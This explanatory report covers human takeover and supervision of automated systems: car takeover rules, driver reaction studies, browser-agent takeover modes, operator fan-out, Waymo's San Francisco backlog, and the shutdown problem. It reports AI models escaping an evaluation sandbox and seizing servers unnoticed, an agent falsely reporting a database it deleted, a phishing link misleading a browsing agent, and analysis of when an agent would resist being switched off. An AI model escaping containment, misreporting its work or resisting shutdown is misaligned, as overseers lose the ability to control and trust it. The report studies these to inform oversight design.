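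Anthropic points out that software is also easier to supervise than much other work because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A developer who interrupts too late can often restore the previous version of a file, while a bookkeeper who interrupts after a payment has gone out may have to ask the recipient to return the money.

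## Taking over: how control passes from machine to person

Stopping a system leaves its task unfinished, and somebody may have to finish it. In a takeover, control passes to a person, who then does all or part of the task directly. Examples are a driver who takes the wheel of an automated car and a traveller who takes control from a booking agent to type in a card number.

ISO/IEC divide a transfer of control into disengagement, in which one party releases a set of control points, and engagement, in which another party takes hold of them. The transfer does not in itself change what the system does. A driver who takes the wheel on a straight road may hold it still, but now has to turn it at the next bend.

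### Gaps and overlaps

If the machine stops controlling before the person takes over, nobody is in control, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in each second of that gap. If the person takes over while the machine is still acting, the two may work against each other. A driver might steer around a tyre lying in the road while the software steers back towards the middle of the lane. Or a traveller tired of waiting for an AI agent to buy a train ticket might buy one directly while the agent completes its own purchase, and end up with two tickets.

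During a handover, there may be a moment when nobody is in control, or one when the machine and the person are both acting. Which is worse depends on whether the task can wait. A booking can usually wait a minute, so the agent should stop before the traveller starts. A moving car can't wait, so the software should keep steering until the driver has hold of the wheel, with a fixed rule about whose input counts in the meantime. Pilots who share an aircraft avoid both problems by confirming the handover aloud. One tells the other to take the controls, the other confirms having them, and the first repeats the confirmation.

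A gap can also arise when every mechanism works. Suppose the agent asks the traveller to complete the payment, but the message appears in a tab the traveller isn't looking at. Each waits for the other to act, and the seats sell out.

ISO/IEC note that there may be uncertainty on both sides of a transfer. A car's software may be unable to detect whether the driver is awake, and the driver may not know what the software was about to do. A transfer also takes time, space and energy, and may have side effects on the surroundings. Ideally, it keeps all of these within reasonable limits and interrupts both the machine and the person as little as possible.

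### From trigger to return

Suppose an automated car is approaching roadworks where the lane markings disappear. A full takeover, including the later return of control, goes as follows:

1. **Trigger:** The software detects that it will soon be unable to follow the lane.
2. **Signal:** The car sounds a chime and shows a request to take over.
3. **Attention:** The driver looks up from a film.
4. **Understanding:** The driver works out that the lane is closed and that a lorry is alongside.
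5. **Confirmation:** The driver takes the wheel, and the car shows that automation is off.
6. **Action:** The driver brakes, lets the lorry pass and changes lane.
7. **Return:** After the roadworks, the driver switches the automation back on, and the car checks that it can drive.

These steps do not always come in this order, and a driver may well grab the wheel before understanding the situation.

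When the person starts the takeover, they have some understanding of the situation before they give any signal. For example, a driver notices roadworks and decides to steer. The software then has to tell a deliberate movement from an accidental one, such as a knee knocking the wheel. When the system requests the takeover, the need for a transfer is clear, but the person may not know why it is needed.

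Handing control back to the machine can also go wrong. Herrmann describes lorry drivers who switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars can set off unwanted braking. Some then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which the assistant switches back on automatically and signals that it is on.

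Switching back on automatically works for an assistant that only adds braking to what the driver is doing. It would be dangerous for software that replaces the driver, because a driver who hadn't noticed it was back on might steer against it, or let go of the wheel too early next time. Such software should come back on only when the driver deliberately activates it.

### Taking over part of a task

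A person need not take over everything. Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention, ordered by the mental effort they are supposed to require:

| Level | What the person does | Example with continuous control | Example with separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system, which later resumes | Suspends an alarm system briefly | Delays an order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes detailed control or changes a result | Drives through a construction site | Enters special requirements in an emergency |
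| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules for the present case | Has the car go slower through a scenic landscape | Stops treating certain goods as a priority |
| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold on a heating system | Has a route planner avoid a road at rush hour |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a time in the future | Reduces garden watering for several days | Holds back a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
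| 6 | Influences several linked processes | Delays several appliances until the sun is out | Holds an order that other deliveries depend on |

The driver in the construction site has fully taken over. Someone who asks the car to go slower has changed one condition of the task, but the machine is still driving.

Herrmann derived the order from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, not from measurements. The order is plausible for planning, since people can drive by routine but have to think ahead to schedule a week of watering. It is less convincing for attention, since someone watching a film can ask for a lower speed without looking up, whereas driving through a construction site requires knowing where everything on the road is.

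Partial takeovers reduce what the person has to do. With a parking assistant, the driver could press a button each time the car should change direction and leave the steering to the software. But the driver then has to keep track of who is doing what, so Herrmann wants the interface to always show how control is shared.

### The takeover request in an automated car

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving. The engineering organisation SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance of this kind leaves responsibility with the driver. At Level 3, the software does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car can bring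 itself to a safe stop without relying on anybody inside. (Remote assistance for driverless cars comes up in the next section.)

The most detailed international rules for Level 3 are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping. According to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original text limited such systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The car must be on a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

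The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. It proceeds like this:

1. The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes vibration if the car is moving.
3. The car keeps driving all this time. It may slow down, but normally may not stop unless the traffic requires it.
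4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a halt with its hazard lights on. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the demand started.
5. Once stopped, the car does not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins the stopping manoeuvre, but the driver can take over at any time, even during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

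The car has to stop where it reduces risk most under the circumstances. If it can change lanes automatically, this may be the hard shoulder. If it can't, it stops in its own lane, so even a car that follows the rules may stop in front of fast traffic.

### How the rules prevent a gap

Most of the regulation's rules on switching off the system are meant to ensure that someone has hold of the wheel when it switches off. A driver can use a dedicated control, but the car must ensure that the driver is in control of the steering at that moment. Steering firmly enough, braking or accelerating also switches the system off, provided the driver is holding the wheel. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive.

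If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the braking overrides the software's control of speed, but the software is designed to keep steering, and the car issues a transition demand. The software can also reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

After the system switches off, it must not hand over automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed. If it did, the car would continue to follow the lane, and a driver who had only half taken over might not notice. Steering support that gradually decreases is allowed, to help the driver get used to steering again.

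The car also has to check that someone is available to take over, so the driver may watch a film but not sleep. It monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and has to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

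### Ten seconds at motorway speed

The ten-second minimum is the same at every speed, but the distance is not. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so in ten seconds it covers about 361 metres. If nobody responds and the car then brakes at a constant 4 m/s², the highest rate it should normally aim for in this manoeuvre, its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 36.1² / 8 ≈ 163 metres.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
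|---|---|---|
| Distance in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total if nobody responds | 201 m | 524 m |
| Minimum forward range of the sensors | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover that range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |

The last two rows show why a takeover request is not enough for a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h, a car with the minimum sensor range reaches an object at the edge of that range in a little over four seconds, about when the warning has to become stronger. The regulation lists a load falling from a truck among the events that lead to a transition demand, but if the load lands directly ahead, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. The regulation requires this emergency manoeuvre whenever a collision is imminent, and the car may delay switching off the automated system until the danger has passed.

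Takeover requests are more useful for events the car can anticipate, such as the end of the motorway. The car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. If it travels at a constant 130 km/h until it starts braking, that means at least 524 metres before the event. Rain, fading lane markings and distant roadworks are intermediate cases, because the car can often slow down to gain time.

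### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, many of them in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20.

Drivers took over more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing something else that required looking away from the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and if the request included sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were also faster in urgent situations, so a short takeover time may only mean that the driver had no time to spare.

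A mean of 2.7 seconds is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. So conditions that slow a typical driver, such as holding a tablet, are likely to slow some drivers much more. Most participants also knew they were in an experiment and that something would probably happen, whereas a commuter may go months without a takeover request.

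Studies are hard to compare because researchers do not always measure the same thing. One study may stop timing when the driver touches the wheel, and another when the car begins to turn. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) argue in *When terminology hinders research* that imprecise terms for transitions of control are holding the field back.

### Hands ready, situation not understood

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know what is happening. In *Is take-over time all that matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) tested this with 79 people in a driving simulator. According to a newsletter by TinyFish, an AI company, drivers who had been reading or watching a video got their hands back on the wheel as fast as those who had been watching the road, but then drove worse, straying 8 to 9 centimetres further from the middle of the lane.

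Nine centimetres is not dangerous in itself, since a car in a motorway lane usually has well over half a metre on each side. But the result shows that reaction time alone does not measure how well a driver takes over. Distraction did not slow the drivers' hands, which can move almost by reflex, but it did affect their driving afterwards. The same lack of understanding could do far more harm when a driver has to decide whether to brake or change lanes, for example.

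TinyFish also reports on a 2026 systematic review that treats recovery after the takeover as a separate quantity for designers. It is the time between the driver's response and the point where the driver's performance becomes acceptable, and it is two to three times as long as the response itself. Combined with the average response of 2.7 seconds, this gives a total of

2.7 + 2 × 2.7 ≈ 8 seconds to 2.7 + 3 × 2.7 ≈ 11 seconds.

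This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies. But it suggests that ten seconds, though well above the 2.7-second average, may be barely enough for an average driver and too little for a slow one.

Regulation 157 requires the car to confirm that a driver who takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand is also looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. This tests whether the driver is paying attention, the third step of the sequence, but not whether they understand the situation. A driver who has just looked up may see a lorry without having realised that it is braking.

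### The next UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the texts, numbered 185, is still a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), so parties can object until the end of January 2027.

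The draft uses the term "fallback user" for a person who may have to take over. One proposal in the drafting papers, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, divides the area a driver should look at into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. The driver may have to look at one or several of these, depending on the situation. This comes closer to testing whether the driver understands the situation, since a driver who is about to change lanes needs to have checked a mirror.

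Another proposal is that the car should continuously give the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting or the colour of the dashboard. Such lighting can show whether the car or the person is driving, but not where other vehicles are. The proposed guidance also encourages manufacturers to test the system with likely users and not only with engineers, who would probably already know what a takeover request means.

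The working group lists transitions from automated driving to driver assistance as a topic for future work. In such a transition, the driver becomes responsible for the car again while the car keeps steering, so little may seem to have changed.

### When no request comes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the sequence:

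| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The car's radar first detected Herzberg |
| About 1 second before | The operator, who had been looking down, looked back at the road |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software determined that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alert sounded, and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator took hold of the wheel |
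| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

For more than four seconds, the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take control. But the system issued no takeover request to alert the operator that the delay had begun.

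The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road, because of distraction by a mobile phone, as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. (The section on authority and law discusses who should be responsible in such cases.)

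An earlier alert might have helped. If one had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, the operator would have had 5.6 seconds to respond, which is twice the average response time but less than the estimated time for a full recovery. That would probably have been enough to brake, which takes less understanding than steering around someone. But the software had not yet determined that Herzberg was in danger, and if the car had sounded an alert for every object it couldn't classify, the alerts would have been constant. The operator might soon have ignored them, as people do with permission prompts.

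People can fail to take control, even when they have plenty of time, if nothing alerts them. TinyFish describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated evaluation environment, gained access to the internet and began moving between computers. Within 13 hours, they had administrative control of several groups of servers. Security software registered signs of this but rated them unimportant and alerted nobody. A response team cut off the models' access about 105 hours and 17,600 actions after their first high-privilege command outside the evaluation environment.

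### When the user takes the browser

Taking over from a browsing agent is usually less urgent, because the web page can be left as it is while the person decides what to do. Feng and colleagues distinguish taking over the agent's environment, such as a browser, from taking over single steps in its workflow. In Cocoa, a research prototype, the user can do some steps of a plan and leave the others to the agent.

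OpenAI's Operator had a takeover mode to keep passwords and payment details away from the agent, whereas a car signals the driver to take over because its software has reached the limit of what it can do.

Operator normally worked from screenshots of the page. When OpenAI announced it in January 2025, the company promised that the agent would not collect or screenshot what the user entered in takeover mode. But Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, so the keystrokes still passed through them. The promise limited what the company recorded, and users had no way to check that OpenAI kept it.

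In watch mode, unlike takeover mode, the agent keeps working while the user supervises. Feng and colleagues report that Operator paused its regular screenshots in both modes. But an agent needs some view of a page to work on it, so it may still get information from an inbox it is sorting, for example.

An agent can use an account after the user logs in, even if the password was hidden from it. The website treats the browser as the user's, so when the agent resumes, it can read the account's messages or change its settings. A user who wants the agent only to check an order needs a more limited form of access, or has to log out again afterwards.

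A version of the hands-ready problem occurs here too. Suppose a malicious link has led the agent to a copy of a bank's website. The agent requests a takeover, and the user sees a familiar login form and fills it in. The user has responded quickly and correctly to the request, but has given the password to a fraudster. Preventing this requires a step before the login, such as checking the web address. A password manager can help because it normally fills in a password only on the website where the user saved it.

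### What a good handover contains

A driver who takes over can see the road, but a person who takes over from an agent often sees only the last page it opened and has to read its log to understand the rest of the situation. TinyFish cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Reading ten steps is manageable, but reading 300 would take longer than many of the tasks.

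Suppose an agent is booking a business trip and asks the traveller to take over. A useful handover might contain:

- **Done:** The agent has booked a hotel for two nights. The traveller can cancel free of charge until Friday.
- **Pending:** A train ticket is in the basket but not paid for. The website will release the seat in 12 minutes.
- **Uncertain:** The invitation gives the meeting's start time as 9:00 but no time zone.
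- **Needed now:** The traveller has to enter the card details and confirm the departure time.

Without the first item, the traveller might book another hotel. The second item shows how much time is left. The third is probably the most valuable, because the booking looks complete and the payment page would not show the problem.

The agent's list of what it is uncertain about is the hardest part of a handover to get right. Software can and should compile the list of completed steps from booking confirmations and other outside records, because an agent's own account can be unreliable, as the Replit agent's false report about the database it had deleted shows. No outside record shows what the agent has misunderstood. An agent that wrongly assumed a meeting was in local time would have no reason to list the time zone as uncertain.

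TinyFish describes a customer-support agent that hands over to an employee when a request falls outside its defined routines, when it cannot retrieve data it needs, or when its confidence in its answer is low. The first two conditions are relatively easy for software to check. The third depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, so an error made with high confidence will not trigger a handover.

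The employee receives the whole conversation with the customer. This avoids the risk of a summary omitting something important, but the customer has to wait while the employee reads it. The conversation may also be incomplete as a handover, since TinyFish notes that the study does not specify whether the employee also receives the agent's tool calls, its unfulfilled promises to the customer or its suggestions for what to do next. If the agent has promised a refund but not yet issued it, the employee needs to know both facts. A short summary with links to the full conversation and the tool calls would let the employee start quickly and look up details as needed.

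When the person has finished, the agent needs to find out what changed. The traveller may have noticed during payment that the train was too early and chosen a later one. If the agent continues from its old plan, it will order a taxi for the wrong time, so it should check the booking again before doing anything else. But the agent cannot know everything that changed in the browser if it was not allowed to see it during the takeover. A more private takeover mode therefore requires the traveller to tell the agent more afterwards.

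## One operator supervising many systems

A driver in an automated car has only one system to take over from, but someone supervising 50 cars can attend to only one at a time, so the other 49 have to operate without help or wait. How many cars one operator can supervise depends on how often the cars need help, how long each one takes, and whether several need help at the same moment.

### How many robots one person can run

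Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities:

- **Neglect time** is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum.
- **Interaction time** is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again, including the time spent thinking.

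Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up a tenth of the person's time, so one person can supervise ten. The "plus one" is the robot receiving help while the other nine work.

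The formula assumes that the robots are alike and work on independent tasks, as do Crandall and Cummings (2007) in their work on robot teams. It also assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. If two of the ten stop together, one stands idle until the operator is free, so ten is an upper limit.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. The operator has to choose a robot, understand its situation, plan what it should do and give the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich expect the first two steps to take longer as robots are added, and they suspect that understanding each robot's situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If each robot needs a minute and a half of help instead of a minute, fan-out in the example drops from ten to seven.

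A long neglect time does not always mean that a robot is performing well. Slowing a robot down extends its neglect time without getting more done. A robot may also appear to be doing well because it is moving quickly towards its goal, even as it enters a dead end. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users frequently noticed such problems before the robot detected them and stepped in early, but someone watching ten robots has less chance of doing so.

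### The queue for help

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars, each of which requests help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. That makes 500 requests an hour, or 500 minutes of work, which keep

500 / 60 ≈ 8.3

operators busy on average. Ten operators can handle 600 requests an hour, so ten are enough. Requests do not arrive evenly, though. If they arrive at random and vary in length in the way standard queueing theory assumes, about half of them have to wait, for an average of 18 seconds over all requests.

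If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and multiplies the cars' requests by five, to 2,500 an hour, the operators still handle only 600, so the queue grows by 1,900 an hour.

It does not keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. If Q is the number of cars waiting or receiving help, then

dQ/dt = 2.5 × (1,000 − Q) − 600,

where 2.5 is the number of requests per hour from each moving car. Starting from an empty queue, Q reaches about 260 after ten minutes and 700 after an hour, and levels off at 760. At that point, three quarters of the fleet is standing still and each request takes over an hour to clear. If the lights come back on after the first hour, clearing the queue takes almost three more hours, unless the waiting cars can then drop their requests and drive on.

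Staffing based on averages works when requests have separate causes, such as a double-parked van in one street and a burst pipe in another. If 500 independent requests are expected in an hour, the actual number would rarely differ from that by more than 45. After a year of ordinary days, ten operators would therefore seem plenty. But a power cut affects all the cars in the area at once. If that led to 2,500 requests in an hour, handling them would take at least 42 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

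### Advice and remote driving

Robotaxi companies use remote staff in two ways. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car. A remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether and how to follow the suggestion.

Most American companies say they use only assistants. Aurora (2026), Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and others described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora's staff cannot drive its lorries remotely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is at or below 2 mph (3 km/h), and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

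According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. If each request took a minute, the assistants could handle at most one request per car every 43 minutes on average. Cars on the road may be able to request help more often than that, since some of the fleet is parked or charging. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

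But outsiders cannot check whether 70 assistants are enough without knowing how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose this. Waymo told the senator that the figure was a trade secret.

Delay matters most for remote driving. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. A car steered from the Philippines at 50 km/h would travel about seven metres during the half-second round trip, not counting the driver's reaction time. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

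An assistant's advice can arrive late without causing a crash because the car controls its own speed and steering while it waits. The companies add that the software will reject unsafe advice, but this safeguard has failed at least once. According to the senator's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether delay played a part, but the wrong answer could have had the same result without any delay.

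For advice, the wait for a free assistant can matter far more than the signal's travel time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

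In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests rise far above normal, and some cars wait at dark intersections for an answer |
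| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out, so some reports were wrong to count more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark signals, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

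The queue model correctly describes the main event, in which one cause produced many requests, answers slowed, and waiting cars stood in the road. It explains the timing less well, since requests surged only after the lights had been out for five hours. Waymo attributes the surge to the scale of the outage as it continued into the evening, combined with the cars' caution at fully dark signals.

The published numbers alone don't explain the failure. If each assistant answered one request a minute, 70 could answer 4,200 an hour. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an answer, they would have finished in an hour and 40 minutes. So the requests must have been tightly bunched or slow to answer, or far fewer than 70 people were available for them. The last explanation is plausible, because the same staff serve other cities and Waymo matches each request to someone certified for it. The figure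 of 70 is also from two months later. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure".

A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. The fan-out formula assumes that tasks are independent, but here an assistant who answers the second car in line achieves nothing until the first one moves.

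The city's emergency services also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

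Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations. These are sensible fixes for power cuts, but a blackout flag doesn't help with other events that can affect a whole fleet, such as gridlock or flooding. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city when flooded streets stopped several cars (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

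### Several AI agents at once

The fan-out formula also applies to a developer who runs several coding agents. If each turn lasts 45 seconds, the median for Claude Code, and the developer needs 30 seconds to read the result and type the next instruction, fan-out is

45 / 30 + 1 = 2.5.

If a turn lasts 45 minutes and takes 15 minutes to check, fan-out is four. The agent runs alone for 60 times as long, but the developer can handle fewer than twice as many agents because there is more to check. (The two checking times are illustrative.)

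A developer who skims the work in three minutes instead of reviewing it for 15 raises fan-out to 16. The formula gives the same result whether a short review is efficient or careless, so a company that measures only how many agents each employee keeps busy will reward people for approving work without reading it.

Switching between agents also takes time, because a developer returning to the third of five agents has to remember what it was supposed to do and what it has already tried. Olsen and Goodrich considered this step the main limit on fan-out, and with agents it may mean going back to a long log each time.

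Agents can also all need help at once. Suppose a company has 200 payment agents, and each needs three minutes of help every four hours. That keeps 2.5 people busy, so the company employs three. One morning the bank changes its login page and all 200 agents stop. At three minutes each, helping them one by one takes 600 minutes of work, or three hours and 20 minutes for the three employees.

A problem that affects every agent at once is worse when it triggers no questions. If a supplier's new invoice format leads every agent to read the tax number as the amount due, the agents may pay without sending a question to the queue. The three employees would then see an empty queue and have no reason to check the payments.

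### Triage, batching and waiting safely

When an operator receives more requests than they can handle, some have to wait. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways to choose which robot gets attention first. The software can present each robot in turn, which takes the operator no effort but treats urgent and trivial cases alike. It can show all the robots and let the operator choose, which gives better choices but takes longer as the number of robots grows. It can also rank the robots by estimated need, but the estimate can be wrong. For example, a security system that ranks cameras by movement can keep showing the guard trees swaying in a storm.

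An operator can reasonably rank problems by dividing the harm each minute of waiting does by the minutes needed to fix the problem, then starting with the highest result. Suppose one car is blocking a fire engine. The blockage does 100 units of harm a minute and takes five minutes to resolve. Twenty other cars each do one unit of harm a minute and take one minute to resolve. Helping the blocking car first makes each of the others wait five minutes longer, which adds 100 units of harm in total, while helping it last makes it wait 20 minutes, which adds 2,000.

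A car's software may not detect that the car is blocking a fire engine two streets away. In San Francisco, the people best placed to report such cases were left waiting on hold. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had created a triage system for operational problems. Since July, a California law has required robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

Batching means handling similar requests together. With Waymo's blackout flag, for example, one decision about a region replaces hundreds about single intersections. The company with 200 stopped payment agents could check the bank's new login page once and apply the decision to all of them. But if it approves a fraudster's copy by mistake, all 200 agents would give the fraudster access, so it is safer to try the login on one agent with a small spending limit first.

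Batching also saves time with a single agent. If a person needs two minutes to recall the task and one minute per answer, answering six questions separately takes 18 minutes, while answering them together takes eight. But the first question goes unanswered until the sixth comes up.

Designers also have to decide what a system does while no operator answers. A car stopped at a dark intersection is not in a safe state, even if it was right not to cross. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. In a city, a car could request help before it reaches the intersection, while it can still pull over, and do so if nobody answers within a fixed time. This works only while there is room at the kerb, which may run out if hundreds of cars need it.

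A company can also reduce the number of systems that might need help. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and says that, if necessary, it will make fewer robotaxis available, add staff or move work to another centre. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips. In the illustrative queue above, about 680 cars would have been waiting by then. Stopping new trips after ten minutes would have left fewer cars on the road to get stuck.

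An AI agent with a question about one invoice can continue with the others while it waits, as long as they do not depend on the answer. But it should ask any questions before starting a step it cannot safely leave half finished, such as moving customer records between databases, because the person who answers may be busy with 20 other agents.

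## Whether a system has reason to accept being switched off

People who design approvals, stops and takeovers usually assume that the system is indifferent to them. This may not be true of a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal. Suppose an agent has to pay 200 invoices and chooses the course of action it expects will get the most of them paid. If the bookkeeper stops it after 50, the other 150 stay unpaid. Preventing the stop could get those 150 paid too, so it is the better course of action by the agent's own measure.

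A system does not need a survival instinct to have a reason to resist being switched off, since being switched off can prevent it from achieving its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, but that it becomes a practical problem only once a system is capable enough to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge. ISO/IEC's definition of controllability covers whether a system can carry out a stop command, but not whether its goal gives it a reason not to.

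Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals. Staying switched on helps an agent get invoices paid, but if it also aims to respect the bookkeeper's wishes, resisting a stop defeats that aim. The argument therefore needs a further premise about which goals a system has and how much each counts. The objection is fair, and it raises the question of which goals would make accepting a stop the better choice.

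### The off-switch game

One answer is to make the system uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a system that aims to do what is good for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the system off.

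Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person lets a good action through and blocks a bad one. The off switch helps the system reach its goal, so the system has no reason to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

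People make mistakes, though. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once, and above that the system does better by not asking. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better than acting only if

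e < 1 − p.

In this example, the system has reason to wait for a person's decision only if the person is wrong less often than the system expects to be. A system that is 99% sure of an action has reason to wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A system that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect judge, and is worse off waiting if the person might err.

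The system's reason to wait for approval also depends on which kind of error the person makes. Let c be the share of bad actions the person stops, and r the share of good actions the person wrongly refuses. In the example, waiting beats acting by 4c − 6r. A tired person who approves everything has c = r = 0, so the system neither gains nor loses by asking and has no reason to bypass the prompt. An erratic person who keeps refusing good actions does give it a reason. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, waiting is better in the example only if they also refuse fewer than about 9% of good actions.

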